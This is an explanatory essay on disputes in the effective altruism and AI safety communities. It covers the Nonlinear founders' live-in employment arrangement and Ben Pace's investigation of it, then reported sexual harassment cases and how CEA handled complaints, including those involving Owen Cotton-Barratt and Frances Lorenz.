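Suppose a researcher works for a nonprofit, rents a room from a stranger and spends weekends with old friends. Quitting would mean losing a salary. If the researcher then moves into a house that the nonprofit's director rents, quitting would also mean finding somewhere to live. If the house is abroad and the director books the flights and holds the car keys, the researcher may need the director's help to get home. And if the only other people around are the director's partner, relatives or guests, the researcher has nobody independent to ask whether the arrangement is normal.

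Each step makes it harder for the employee to leave, though it can look like generosity and the director may mean it that way. A free room saves rent, and travelling together is fun. But a disagreement about wages also becomes a disagreement with a landlord and a friend, so the employee has more reason to let it go. The director then hears fewer complaints and may believe that everyone is happy.

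The law gives less help in such a household as well. A tenant named on a lease usually has a right to notice, while a guest in someone else's holiday rental usually does not. (A household shared by a funder and its advisers raises a different problem, conflict of interest.)

### Nonlinear's household

Kat Woods and Emerson Spartz founded Nonlinear in 2021. Ozy Brennan, who reviewed the case in *Practically A Book Review*, describes an organisation with many small projects, including a podcast of forum posts read aloud by software, prizes for blog posts, and fast grants to charities that lost funding when FTX failed. Emerson Spartz paid for most of it with money from his earlier internet companies. He and Woods were a couple and lived with his brother, Drew Spartz. The three moved between Airbnbs once or twice a month.

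Most of Nonlinear's staff worked remotely, but two, known publicly only by the pseudonyms "Alice" and "Chloe", lived in the house. Chloe answered a job advertisement and worked as an assistant and operations manager from January to July 2022. Alice met the founders at an EA conference and began travelling with them in November 2021 while still working remotely for someone else. She gave up that job after two months, started working on Nonlinear's projects and left in June 2022.

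Ben Pace of Lightcone Infrastructure, who later investigated the founders, paraphrased their position as wanting colleagues who would also be part of their "family unit". Emerson Spartz called this a good summary but said some points needed clarifying. This mixing of roles left even the founders unsure who worked for them. In *All of Ben Pace's Comments + Replies*, Pace recalls asking when Alice had become an employee, and Woods answering that each of the three would give a different date. Woods thought she had been managing Alice since February. By Pace's account, Emerson Spartz had regarded Alice as a companion who chose to collaborate, and her monthly $1,000 as a gift.

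Chloe published an account of daily life in the house a few days after Pace's post. While the group was staying in isolated mountain towns in Puerto Rico, she needed to make three medical trips to a city half an hour's drive away. She expected the founders to say that driving her was not worth their time, so she looked for other reasons to go and pointed out that the city had the only shop selling Emerson Spartz's favourite breakfast cereal. She says the founders praised such manoeuvres and awarded "points" for them. They also gave everyone's time an hourly value, highest for the founders and lowest for Chloe.

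Her account of a day off on St Martin shows how work mixed with leisure. The others decided to visit St Barths, and Emerson Spartz asked her to arrange it, although she told him she badly needed the day to herself. She had under an hour to check passports and Covid rules for seven people and get them to a ferry. When they arrived, she rang about ten rental firms to find him a quad bike while the group had coffee. Nonlinear describes the same day as a free trip to a Caribbean island that required one hour's work on a weekend. The founders say that she complained and it never happened again.

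They also deny that the job was drudgery. They say that assistant work took about 10% of Chloe's hours, according to her own time records, and that they set aside a quarter of her time for professional development. Chloe had applied to be an assistant, and laundry and packing were part of the job. This is a fair answer to the complaint about chores, but a weaker one to the complaint about the cereal, because an assistant in an ordinary office can get to a doctor without persuading the boss.

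Alice and Drew Spartz began a casual relationship, and Alice alleges that Woods told her to become monogamous or probably leave the organisation. Woods says she had no objection to polyamory and had even suggested other people for Alice to date, but thought it a bad idea for her to date a colleague and housemate who was the boss's brother. On either account, the dispute about Alice's relationship also involved her job and home.

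Leaving was hard for both of them. A friend of Chloe's who heard about the conditions offered to pay for flights and pressed her to quit at once. Chloe then promised to book a ticket by a certain date, and did. Alice left with about €700 in the bank, by her account. The founders offered to pay for a week's room in London, and also offered her rooms with their friends if she promised not to tell those friends lies about them. The founders saw this as helping someone they thought was slandering them, but Pace thought they were offering a person in need a bed on condition of silence. He listed this among his reasons for refusing to work with Nonlinear again.

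Nonlinear stresses that only 2 of its 21 staff complained of mistreatment on this scale, and that everyone who worked there in the following year and a half left a positive review overall. That 2 in 21 figure is relevant to judging the organisation as a whole, but the relevant group for judging the living arrangement is staff who lived with the founders. Pace counted two of those, and if his count is right, both had a very bad time. Two people are too few to prove that the house was the cause, but the good reviews from remote staff are not evidence against that explanation.

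### What the records support

Woods replied within about a day of Pace's post with *A quick update from Nonlinear* (Woods, 2023), which used screenshots to contest one of the post's most upsetting stories, about food. The full reply came on 12 December 2023, with an appendix of about 200 pages containing messages, bank records and interview transcripts. The table sets out the main claims as they stood after that reply.

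| Claim about Nonlinear | Nonlinear's answer | Status |
|---|---|---|
| It failed to pay promised salary | Bank records show payments on time | Withdrawn. Pace wrote that Alice did not claim this. She was owed about €2,900 when she quit, which Nonlinear paid within a week and describes as expenses she had filed late |
| Chloe's pay was to be worth about $75,000 a year, and she got far less | The deal was $1,000 a month plus living costs, which the founders valued at about $70,000 | Records favour Nonlinear (an interview transcript, texts and a contract), though the contract reached Chloe six days after she started |
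| Nobody would fetch vegan food when Alice had Covid | There was vegan food in the house, and the founders went out for more | Records contradict it. Oliver Habryka of Lightcone called the claim "pretty debunked" |
| Woods asked Alice to carry illegal drugs across a border | It was legal medicine from a pharmacy | Partly admitted. Both sides accept that the request covered ADHD medication. Habryka believes it also covered recreational drugs, but has not shown proof |
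| Staff could not live apart from the founders | Alice did so for at least six weeks | Disputed |
| The founders discouraged contact with family and partners | Chloe's boyfriend stayed for two of her five months, at Nonlinear's expense | Records contradict a ban, but cannot rule out informal pressure |
| Chloe drove for a month or two without a licence | She was keen to drive, could have taken taxis and risked only a small fine | Admitted, except for the pressure |
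| Woods threatened Alice's career | Woods warned that she would tell her own side if Alice kept spreading falsehoods | Supported in substance. The founders defend the warning as fair |
| Emerson Spartz spoke of hiring someone to stalk an enemy | He was describing what other people might do | Anonymous allegation, denied |

Nonlinear's documents are most effective against absolute claims, such as that nobody would get food, because bank statements and texts can settle them. The documents are much less useful for deciding whether someone felt free to refuse a request, which only the five people in the house could have observed.

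Both sides agree that the founders housed the two staff, chose where everyone lived and paid them mostly in kind. Nonlinear had received $599,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker, in the first half of 2022. But Pace reported that the money for Alice and Chloe came from Emerson Spartz personally and that the nonprofit never legally employed either of them. If so, a funder checking the nonprofit's payroll would not have found them. Nonlinear replies that Chloe had a work contract and that it did all the accounting the law required. Brennan was unconvinced, and in *Against Nonlinear* criticised the organisation for disregarding legally required paperwork and important accounting.

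The fear of retaliation is harder to assess. Alice and Chloe told many people in EA about their experiences over about a year and a half, and the founders say they never retaliated in that time. But Pace reported that Woods told him she gave Alice bad references and advised people not to hire or fund her. Woods might call that an honest warning about someone who makes false accusations, but a junior person hoping for a grant would probably see it as retaliation.

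### What the pay was worth

Nonlinear's figure of about $70,000 a year consisted of a $12,000 stipend and roughly $58,000 in rent, food, travel and other benefits. Over six months that comes to about $35,000, of which $6,000 is cash. The table below compares this package with an ordinary $70,000 salary, assuming the salaried employee pays 20% in tax and spends $2,500 a month on living costs. It ignores any tax on the package.

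| Over six months | Nonlinear's package | $70,000 salary |
|---|---:|---:|
| Stated value | $35,000 | $35,000 |
| Cash paid | $6,000 | $35,000 |
| Tax | $0 | $7,000 |
| Living costs the employee pays | $0 | $15,000 |
| Most the employee could save | $6,000 | $13,000 |

After quitting, $6,000 would cover a little over two months at the same cost of living, and $13,000 would cover about five. The real gap is larger, because the salaried employee still has a flat the day after resigning, while the other has to buy a flight and put down a deposit on a room. The $29,000 of benefits doesn't help at that point, since benefits such as a stay in a villa can't be saved for later.

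Someone paid in cash can also choose to live cheaply. *Effective Aspersions* (TracingWoodgrains, 2023), a long critique of Pace's investigation, makes this point with an example from TracingWoodgrains's time in the US Air Force. At first the Air Force provided housing and food and paid about $2,200 a month, of which TracingWoodgrains saved roughly 90%. Later it paid allowances for housing and food instead, and TracingWoodgrains saved much more by finding cheaper versions of both.

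Benefits in kind are also worth less to the recipient than to the payer. Nonlinear paid for Chloe to travel to St Barths on a day when she wanted to be alone. A professional nanny, commenting on Nonlinear's reply, explained that experienced household staff do not count travel with an employer as pay, but charge for the travel time and often ask for an extra daily sum for being away from home. Other readers asked how anyone could calculate such a package fairly, for instance whether a couple sharing a bedroom should pay half as much of the rent. Chloe alleges that Emerson Spartz counted a laptop he had bought her towards her January pay, although nobody had said beforehand that it would count.

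Cash pay can be late as well as small. Chloe received her whole stipend, $5,500, in one payment when she left. Nonlinear says she caused the delay herself, because she ran the payroll. She had none of this money while deciding whether to quit. She had savings from earlier jobs, but says she felt so financially controlled that she forgot about them and stopped checking her bank statements.

Alice's position is more disputed. By her account, she received no pay for the first five months, then about $1,000 a month for two months, and around $6,000 after leaving. Nonlinear says that three months into the job it let her set her own pay, and that she chose $72,000 a year ($6,000 a month). It also says that, by her own account, she had a business earning about $3,000 a month. If that income was real and she had access to it, she was much less trapped than Pace's readers would have thought.

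Such a package is not abusive in itself. Saving $6,000 in six months is more than many new graduates manage, and Chloe appears to have known the terms. TracingWoodgrains compares the job to their own Mormon mission, which they left without feeling exploited, although missionaries at the time paid $10,000 to serve for two years. Such a job is fairly safe for a young person with a family to go home to, but a bad choice for someone with no savings and nowhere to go.

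### Pace's investigation

Pace used to decide who could work from Lightcone's offices. When Woods and Drew Spartz applied to visit in early 2023, most of their references were good, but one person reported that former employees felt exploited and were afraid to come forward. Pace let them come, partly because a rule of banning people on vague anonymous claims would be easy to abuse. On the first day of the visit, someone else in the office told him that two employees had terrible experiences at Nonlinear, which prompted him to investigate. Woods told him that Alice was dangerous and untruthful, and that she wanted an understanding with staff that neither side would say bad things about the other. Pace told her that he opposed such a policy on principle, and it added to his concerns.

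Pace spent the next six months looking into Nonlinear and spoke to 10 to 15 people who had dealt with its founders. In the post he published in early September, he estimated that the work had taken 100 to 200 hours. He later put it at about 320 hours, and Habryka estimated that Lightcone's staff had spent around 1,000 in all. At the top of the post, Pace told readers that he had mostly searched for negative information and asked them to allow for that.

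The founders had little time to answer. Pace told them about the planned post only on the Friday before it came out. About 60 hours before publication they had a three-hour call, in which they disputed many of its claims and asked for a week to gather evidence. Pace and Habryka refused. On the last day Spencer Greenberg, a longtime member of the community, read a draft and warned of errors, some of which Pace corrected. Two hours before the deadline Greenberg sent messages that contradicted the story about vegan food. Lightcone decided it was too late to change the post. By then the founders had threatened to sue for libel unless they got the extra week.

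After publishing, Pace paid Alice and Chloe $5,000 each from his own money, as he had announced in the post. Most mainstream American newspapers forbid paying sources because money can influence what they say. That is less of a concern here if neither woman expected the payment until late in the process. Nonlinear's objection is stronger. It says Pace had committed to paying the $10,000 before he saw its evidence, which would make it harder for him to accept that his sources had misled him. Pace also had a connection to one side through a friend of Chloe's, whom he knew fairly well and who had first warned him about Nonlinear.

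### Whether Pace should have waited

TracingWoodgrains, a law student who works for a podcast, first heard of Nonlinear the day after its long reply came out and published a critique six days later. It argues that Pace's team spent a thousand hours on events only five people had witnessed while keeping three of those five uninformed. By this standard, the number of hours is irrelevant, and a writer who expects new facts to contradict the story is not ready to publish.

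Habryka replied that no investigative reporter could work under such a rule. He and TracingWoodgrains then drafted a neutral description of the dilemma, which TracingWoodgrains put to three journalists. Katie Herzog said she would have delayed publication, with or without a threat to sue. Jesse Singal thought it depended on how quickly the group could produce proof, and did not want to let it stall indefinitely. Helen Lewis of *The Atlantic* would not have promised sources a publication date, but she considered the request for more time a judgement call, since subjects sometimes use a delay to get their own version out first. Herzog and Singal employ TracingWoodgrains, though neither knew which case the question was about.

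Pace gave several reasons for publishing when he did. His sources feared retaliation, and he believed he would not have got their evidence without promising to keep the investigation quiet. Habryka added that five to ten people had planned around the date to prepare for any fallout. Pace also thought it best to share serious and credible accusations early. People had known of accusations against Sam Bankman-Fried while he was still a minor figure, and Pace wanted a way to catch such people before they became powerful. He treated silencing critics as especially serious because it hides every other kind of misconduct. He admitted that he had almost no experience of this kind of work.

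The case for secrecy is strong for the research period but much weaker for the final week. The founders knew who Alice and Chloe were (Pace had first heard the names from Woods), and once he told them about the post, they had the motive and the opportunity to retaliate. Waiting another week would have prolonged that existing danger, but it would also have given him time to correct the story about food, describe the drugs more precisely and look at the records of Chloe's pay. He could then have published the rest, which would still have been a serious indictment.

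The threat to sue probably hurt Nonlinear's cause. One reader wrote that it cut their sympathy for the founders by about 98%. Pace said he had nowhere near enough money to defend a libel case, and that if people accepted such suits, readers would hear accusations only from those with rich backers. TracingWoodgrains answered that going to court is a basic right, and noted that under American common law someone who repeats a defamatory claim can be liable even when naming the source. Libel law lets an accused person force someone to examine the evidence, but it favours whoever can afford the lawyers.

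### A forum acting as a court

Without a public post, Nonlinear would still not have had a fair private hearing. Alice and Chloe had taken their complaints to several people in 2022, including the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), and had asked CEA not to tell Nonlinear. Some organisations then quietly limited their dealings with Nonlinear, and CEA stopped inviting its founders to speak at conferences. They were therefore already penalising Nonlinear for claims it had not had a chance to answer. Pace objected to this kind of process, in which people may not know what they have supposedly done or why others are punishing them.

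CEA's Community Health team does not see itself as a court either. Chana, a manager on the team, wrote after the post that "we don't see pursuing justice as our mission". The team seldom publishes what it finds, partly because of the time it takes and partly because people ask for confidentiality. It may also decline to act if a complainant will not let it hear the other side. These limits are reasonable for a team that gives advice, but they leave nobody responsible for establishing what happened.

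So the job fell to readers of LessWrong and the EA Forum. They learned a good deal. Both sides published evidence, Chloe spoke for herself, and people who had heard only rumours could read the founders' answer. Some readers changed their minds. One who read the December reply and about half the appendix decided that Nonlinear had a stronger case than it first seemed and that Pace had been somewhat careless with facts, but still found Chloe's account credible and worrying.

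However, forums lack most of what makes a court reliable. Nobody could compel a witness to answer or hand over a complete set of messages, so each side chose which documents to show. Pace both gathered the evidence and announced conclusions, including a recommendation that professional communities exclude Nonlinear. His employer runs LessWrong, one of the sites where readers were weighing the case. Pace published the accusations in September, and Nonlinear's full defence came in December, after most readers had moved on. When one commenter polled readers on the refusal to delay publication, the largest group of voters supported it, but they voted before seeing what a delay might have produced.

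A forum also has no rules about what evidence is fair. In its reply, Nonlinear blamed the two employees' distress on long-standing mental health problems and gave details of their histories. It argued that readers needed a plausible explanation of why two people would feel so badly treated in good jobs. It said Alice had made many earlier accusations against other people but withheld the specifics, so readers could not check whether those accusations were false. Much less of this argument applied to Chloe, whom Woods had called "fine" when she first spoke to Pace. The reply also put paraphrases in quotation marks, so readers could easily mistake Nonlinear's wording for what Pace, Alice or Chloe had written.

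The founders included a mock exposé of Pace, based on anonymous complaints, to show how easily one-sided reporting can ruin anyone, and then told readers not to draw conclusions from it. It demonstrates the weakness of such reporting well, but it also put new, unproven allegations about a living person in front of thousands of people, which is what the founders were objecting to.

Both outcomes discourage the next employee or employer in a dispute. An employee with a complaint has seen former staff's mental health argued about in public, and an employer has seen that a week's delay may be refused even when it has documents to show. TracingWoodgrains describes a better procedure, in which a panel investigating a rationalist meetup organiser told him about the allegations promptly, let him present evidence and left the unsubstantiated claims out of its report. That took several volunteers and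 the consent of the people involved, and a forum cannot count on having either.

### Where the case stands

In December 2023 Pace wrote that he was checking the two or three points on which Nonlinear most contradicted him, and that he would publish the results and correct any mistakes. Almost a year and a half later, TracingWoodgrains reported that no reply had come. In the same review, TracingWoodgrains conceded that it would have been better to wait for Lightcone's response before writing such a full critique, but stood by its conclusions, including the call for Pace to retract the post and apologise.

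Nonlinear decided not to sue, on the grounds that a lawsuit would make an AI catastrophe more likely. No court or outside investigator has issued findings on the dispute, so the evidence consists of competing testimony and of documents that one party selected.

The founders say they no longer live with employees, have made all staff remote and will not use the same form of pay again. They regard the accusations as almost entirely false, misleading or exaggerated. Chloe was glad that the living arrangement had ended, but thought the main cause of what had happened to her was how the founders treated people.

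## Sexual harassment and the handling of complaints

Some complaints of sexual harassment in these communities concern incidents at parties, conferences and group houses, where no employer is in charge but some of the people present can influence who gets jobs and grants. A woman harassed at a party may be able to turn only to friends, the police or a charity that runs conferences. Other complaints come from workplaces, where the employer has legal duties and an employee can also use its complaints procedure, if it works.

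The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) figures in the best-documented cases of both kinds. CEA is an EA organisation rather than an AI safety one, but many people enter AI safety through its conferences and forum. *Stewardship* (Robinson and Howie, 2025) sets out CEA's plans for 2025 and 2026, which include expanding the EA community and improving its image.

### What women told TIME and Bloomberg

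In February 2023 TIME published the accounts of seven women connected to EA who said they had experienced misconduct ranging from harassment and coercion to sexual assault. The article drew on interviews with more than 30 people. Other people involved and friends the women had confided in soon afterwards supported the accounts, as did messages from the time. Many of the women asked for anonymity because a few people and organisations controlled the best jobs in EA, so most of the allegations are anonymous.

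Keerthana Gopalakrishnan, an AI researcher, said on the record that men at informal EA gatherings tried three times in one year to persuade her to join a polyamorous group (one whose members openly have several partners), and shamed or pressured her when she declined. After a more troubling incident, which she has not described publicly, she wrote on the EA Forum that the culture was hostile to women and that men controlled most access to funding. She took the post down after one reader called it "bigoted" against polyamorous people and another said it would "pollute the epistemic environment".

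Sonia Joseph was 22 and starting a career in AI research when she had dinner with a prominent man in the field who was nearly twice her age. She told TIME that he argued for "pedophilic relationships" as a way of passing on knowledge, and that she felt he was grooming her. Her roommate confirmed that Joseph had described the dinner to her. Another woman, who had dated the same man, alleged that he once attempted a sexual act on her while she was asleep. TIME did not name him.

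Bloomberg followed in March 2023 with an article that was more directly about AI safety. It interviewed eight women, five of whom alleged sexual assault or misconduct. One woman said that a prominent AI researcher had sexually abused her, and that she lost job offers and conference talks after she confronted him. She said others in the community told her that allegations of misconduct were holding back AI safety. Another woman, who had reported an AI researcher to the San Francisco police, said people questioned her mental health to discredit her. Bloomberg also retold the 2018 allegations against Brent Dill.

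Gopalakrishnan and Joseph appear in both articles, so the counts of seven and eight women overlap. It is also unclear how many of the accused worked on AI safety, because Bloomberg treated rationalists, effective altruists and AI safety researchers as one subculture, and an "AI researcher" may not work on safety. One of TIME's sources, herself a researcher, blamed the wider industry in *Why I Spoke to TIME Magazine*. She pointed to the gap in power between wealthy AI researchers and young women trying to start careers or companies, and to parties with drugs and no effective way to enforce rules. Those conditions could also exist at AI companies that do no safety work.

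### Objections to the two articles

Julia Wise, who then oversaw community wellbeing at CEA, accepted that sexual harassment had happened but questioned how far EA was responsible. Some of the accused had attended one event years earlier and had little to do with the movement since. She asked TIME how anyone could tell "a community problem" from "a Bay Area problem or sex problem". After publication she added that her team had acted on some of the incidents years before, for example by banning the accused. In other cases it had offered help and received no answer, or had never heard of the incident.

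Readers of the Bloomberg article similarly said that several of the cases were more than five years old, that some concerned rationalists with no role in EA, and that the article said too little about what had already happened to the accused. One woman wrote that she had found EA no worse than other communities and was tired of seeing good reports get less attention than salacious ones.

She also cited the blogger Scott Alexander's argument that a journalist could fill a newspaper with true stories of crimes by cardiologists, even if cardiologists were more law-abiding than average, because there are so many of them. The same could be true of EA, which had more than 6,000 attendees at its main conferences in 2022. Another reader replied that journalists probably find only a small share of cases, because many victims tell no one or only a therapist, and many of those a reporter does find decline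 to be interviewed.

Both arguments are sound, so the articles cannot show whether harassment is more or less common in EA than elsewhere. They are better evidence of how people reacted to complaints, because some of those reactions are on record.

### When a social circle controls careers

A social circle has no equivalent of the rule a company can set against managers dating the people they supervise, and it may not be clear who has power over whom. A woman with seven years in an especially male part of EA described the result in the online discussion of the TIME article. For a while, it felt as if every senior researcher she asked for mentorship tried to date her instead, then avoided her after she turned him down. She said that together they had seriously harmed her career. But most of them were respectful, and she could not say that any one man had clearly misbehaved, because an invitation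 to a coffee shop or a walk on the beach could have been about research.

She later moved to the Bay Area for a PhD, where a couple of people controlled access to the workspace, networking events and extra funding she needed. As far as she knew they were all men, and one or more had shown romantic interest in her. There were so few women in her field that she did not think she could complain anonymously. She had never reported anything to CEA and could not think of anything its staff could have done.

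Several of TIME's sources blamed polyamory, saying it let influential men recruit younger women while presenting polyamory as the more rational way to live. One former EA data scientist guessed that about 30% of the community was polyamorous, but there is no good data. Many women in EA share partners happily. In the accounts that TIME and Bloomberg published, the men tended to be older or to have a say over the woman's career, which would be a problem however many partners they had. Polyamory may add to the problem because a man who is already in a relationship has one less reason not to ask other women out.

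### The house in San Francisco

TIME's most detailed case took place in a large Victorian house where AI researchers, start-up founders and others lived together. About a third of the residents were effective altruists. The house often hosted effective altruism events but had no formal tie to the movement. A man and a woman ran the house, holding the lease and collecting the rent.

In late 2021 the man's former girlfriend told the female co-leader that he had committed sexual misconduct. The co-leader said he had once climbed into her bed without her consent, and recommended that he step down. Both women say the other residents then turned against the co-leader. The man denied both allegations. He told TIME that his former girlfriend had accused him only months after a messy breakup, and that the co-leader was using the claims to keep control of the house. The San Francisco police confirmed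 that the women had filed two reports but would not say how the department had handled them.

The residents discussed the matter in a shared document, which TIME saw. One asked how to live with someone who might have done something horrible. Another replied that between 1% and 10% of people have committed sexual assault, depending on the definition, so the probability of living with such a person was between 27% and 96%.

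That calculation works for a group of about 31 people. If each has a 1% chance of being an offender, the chance that at least one is an offender is 1 − 0.99³¹, or 27%. At 10% each, it is 96%. But these are the odds that a house of that size contains an offender before anyone has complained. The residents had to judge one man after two women had accused him, and the calculation didn't include either accusation.

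They brought in a mediator known locally for handling such disputes. The female co-leader recalls the mediator telling her that the worst possible outcome would be to destroy the man's career and that "you should never go to the police". The mediator recommended that both leaders step down, though only the man was accused of misconduct. In the end, only he resigned. The mediator told TIME that this account misrepresented her words. She said she often advises against going to the police because it can traumatise people again, and that she wanted the woman to step down because others had accused her of using the allegations to seize power. In a separate dispute, the mediator advised both sides while dating the accused man, though she did not regard that as an official mediation.

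The mediator said she believed the women, and avoiding the police can be a reasonable choice for a victim. But the residents were choosing among friends, and nobody in the house was responsible for gathering evidence or protecting the person who complained.

### What the Community Health team can do

CEA's Community Health team takes complaints even when nobody involved works for CEA. Wise told TIME that she had received about 20 complaints a year for seven years, ranging from uncomfortable comments to serious allegations. The team can ban people from CEA's events, advise group organisers and employers, and speak to the accused person if the complainant agrees. It cannot dismiss anyone from another organisation, evict a tenant or force a witness to talk.

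In August 2022 Wise described the considerations her team tries to balance, including taking action against bad behaviour, avoiding unfair harm to someone's reputation and giving people "a second or third chance". Critics thought that last phrase would discourage victims from coming forward. Wise later explained that she had meant people who make inappropriate comments and improve after feedback, not people who commit assault.

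She also favoured keeping restrictions as private as possible. If a complaint is false, the accused suffers less, and if it is true, the team has still kept him away from CEA's conferences. But a private ban does little to protect women he meets elsewhere. He can still attend house parties and interview job candidates, and neither the host nor the candidate has any way to know about the ban.

Some people do not know that the team exists or what it does. A reader of the TIME article said none of the materials for newcomers seemed to mention it. Another had attended EA events since 2018 but only learned around 2022 that the team investigated complaints and banned people.

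### The complaints about Owen Cotton-Barratt

One of the seven women in TIME's report described an "influential figure in EA" who picked out promising students and steered them towards sought-after jobs. He had arranged for her to fly to Britain for a job interview, and she was surprised to find that she would be staying in his home. She alleged that when she arrived, he told her he needed to masturbate before seeing her.

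The man was Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had since joined the board of Effective Ventures UK, then CEA's legal parent. He resigned on 11 February 2023, about a week after the article. Zabel, Beckstead and colleagues reported in *EV UK board statement on Owen's resignation* that Cotton-Barratt's account differed from TIME's in scope and emphasis, but that he believed he had made significant mistakes. He also gave up his role organising the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for people who work on existential risk.

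The woman had reported Cotton-Barratt to Wise in 2021, several years after the incident. Wise told her that she was friends with Cotton-Barratt. They went ahead anyway because neither could think of a better option, though the woman thought it unhealthy for people with power in EA to be so closely connected. Wise spoke to Cotton-Barratt and some of his colleagues, and he apologised. The woman wrote that she felt relieved.

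Wise then learned, in some cases from Cotton-Barratt himself, of a couple of other questionable interactions with women. None seemed as serious on its own, but she later said she should have taken the pattern more seriously. A few months before the TIME article, he told her he had made another woman uncomfortable, and Wise did not contact that woman. Wise had told two members of the parent charities' boards some of what she knew, but had not properly considered that Cotton-Barratt was also a board member. She informed the full boards only after the article came out. Asked whether they would ever have heard without it, Wise said she hoped she would have seen the need to tell them, but "it's possible I wouldn't have".

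The boards of the UK charity and its American counterpart hired the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills to investigate both Cotton-Barratt and the Community Health team. Effective Ventures' *EV investigation into Owen and Community Health* (January 2024) reports the boards' finding that Cotton-Barratt had on multiple occasions expressed sexual or romantic interest in women who were younger and less influential than he was, including after Wise had told him such behaviour was inappropriate. Some women could not easily avoid him, including one who was staying in his house. The boards called this sexual misconduct and said it had caused substantial harm that he should at least partly have foreseen.

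They banned him from their activities for two years, counted from his resignation, and required him to take training on sexual misconduct before he returned. The ban covered jobs, events and shared offices, but only at projects belonging to Effective Ventures, which was already breaking up into separate organisations.

The boards also found that the Community Health team had made important but unintentional mistakes. The team had no formal way to hand over a case when a caseworker knew the accused, and no clear policy on when to tell the boards. Few people checked Wise's decisions, and her manager knew only some of the facts. The boards considered dismissing or suspending staff but decided against it.

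Two boards reached these conclusions, drawing on an outside investigation. To protect the women's identities, only the boards and their lawyers saw the full report, so readers cannot check the reasoning. Cotton-Barratt accepted the general picture, writing that he "took actions which were misguided and wrong, and hurt people". He disputed one finding, that he had kept trying to contact a woman after she asked him to stop. A supporter says he has evidence in writing against it.

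Wise apologised too. Her team now assigns more than one person to difficult cases, especially those involving powerful people. In one recent case, two caseworkers wrote their questions and proposals separately before comparing them. The team was also developing a way to get independent opinions about anyone with power over it. That would address a larger conflict than Wise's friendship, since Cotton-Barratt had helped to govern the charity that employed the person investigating him.

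### The Lorenz case at CEA

Cotton-Barratt's case suggested that CEA needed better procedures, and its parent body, Effective Ventures, adopted some. *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures* (Robinson, 2024), published in October, describes a series of reforms there, including new anti-harassment policies. Zachary Robinson was by then CEA's chief executive, and the following month he received a document about members of his staff.

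Frances Lorenz, who helped organise CEA's EA Global conferences, published the post *CEA's response to sexual harassment* on 27 February 2026. It is the main source for the account below, and Robinson confirmed much of it in a public reply.

In the summer of 2024 Lorenz survived a rape unconnected to CEA or EA. That November a colleague, whom she calls "Riley", wrote a long document about several people. In it Riley described the rape, calling it "sex", speculated about Lorenz's mental health and mentioned having twice asked her out. Riley sent the document to the personnel department, Robinson, Riley's manager and two other colleagues. The chief operating officer and the in-house lawyers read it later. At least 11 people eventually had access to it, in an organisation of about 50.

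None of the managers told Lorenz about the document. She found out from one recipient, who later read parts of it aloud to her and repeatedly said, "You can't let HR know I told you." Lorenz contacted the Community Health team, which had the two employees' teams moved into separate rooms. CEA then told Community Health to stay out of a personnel matter. For nine months, nobody from management spoke to Lorenz about the document. She had nightmares about new documents, often froze when she met Riley in the office, and sometimes skipped lunch to avoid the cafeteria.

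Lorenz filed a formal complaint in August 2025. CEA's own lawyers interviewed her, and an outside lawyer made the decision. In October they told her that the conduct met the definition of harassment. CEA ordered her and Riley to avoid contact, though they worked in the same office, and staff suggested assigned mealtimes and designated walking routes. CEA also promised training for managers and new policies. But Riley could still attend staff retreats and the conferences that Lorenz's job was to organise, and Lorenz resigned.

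She then appealed to CEA's board, which appointed a second outside investigator. He found that the conduct was sexual harassment under the UK's Equality Act 2010, and that CEA had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. British employers have had a specific duty to take such steps only since late October 2024, a few weeks before Riley wrote the document. The investigator saw no evidence that managers had recognised the harassment and chosen to ignore it, but he found it hard to understand why none of them had seen that sharing such personal information was inappropriate.

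CEA's response then changed. It started a process that ended in Riley's resignation, hired an experienced personnel manager and issued a policy on personal relationships at work. Robinson sent Lorenz a written apology that used the words "sexual harassment" for the first time. Lorenz agreed not to bring legal claims in return for compensation. CEA paid for a lawyer to advise her and accepted a settlement without a confidentiality clause, which surprised the lawyer.

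Lorenz is grateful for that and says CEA never tried to stop her from writing. She had, however, told the board that she would not sign anything that kept her quiet. British law also requires employees to take independent advice before giving up such claims, and employers usually pay for it. No court has ruled on the case, and CEA has not published either investigator's report.

### Robinson's apology and Lorenz's answer

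Robinson apologised publicly in a comment on the post and included himself among those who had failed Lorenz. He explained that Riley had complained to the personnel department about a colleague's behaviour. An employer has to keep such complaints confidential, assess them fairly and avoid punishing the person who makes them. Staff had concentrated on those duties and failed to investigate what else the document contained. CEA should have opened an inquiry without waiting for Lorenz to ask. Robinson said that CEA had begun training and would hire more staff, but was still far from where it needed to be.

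Lorenz did not accept that CEA had been too focused on standard procedure. In her view, the document stopped being a confidential complaint as soon as Riley sent it to five people. She argued that the personnel department could have told Riley to stop sharing it, asked for a version without the private details, and handled the passages about her separately. She also pointed out that CEA could not have relied on her to complain, because under its own process she would not have known the document existed.

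A few readers defended CEA. One argued that an employer should not alert the subject of a complaint or act against the person who made it, and that the full document had probably looked like a messy complaint with too much personal detail. That might explain a few days of confusion, but not nine months. Nobody has shown that the complaint was about Lorenz. She and Riley worked on different teams, and no manager raised a problem with her behaviour.

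Lorenz also asked why the outcome changed so much after the appeal. The two differences she knew of were that she had announced she would write publicly and that a respected, more senior man in the community had contacted Robinson on her behalf. A more innocent explanation is that CEA may have responded to the second investigator's graver finding. Robinson has said that the law limits what he can disclose, so outsiders cannot tell which of these mattered most.

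### Why so many people failed to act

CEA's lawyers told the second investigator that staff valued candour and were unusually open with their managers. He did not regard this as an excuse. Lorenz's team was just as open, and to her knowledge nobody on it harassed anyone. Openness may explain why Riley felt free to write the document, but it is a poor explanation for how its readers responded.

Lorenz's trust caused problems later, when she relied on CEA's lawyers to run a fair process. The lawyers considered whether there had been harassment but not specifically sexual harassment, and later said this was because she had not asked them to. CEA also did not investigate the managers who had read the document, although its policy required managers to act on suspected harassment. The lawyers said they had wanted to finish quickly for her benefit, but they never asked her whether she wanted that.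 Someone who assumes everyone is on the same side is less likely to hire a lawyer or ask what an investigation will cover.

Lorenz also thought that CEA paid too much attention to what Riley had meant. Good intentions alone are not a defence under the Equality Act, because unwanted sexual conduct is harassment if it has the "purpose or effect" of violating someone's dignity or creating a hostile or degrading environment. Whoever decides must consider how the person felt, the circumstances, and whether it was reasonable for the conduct to have that effect.

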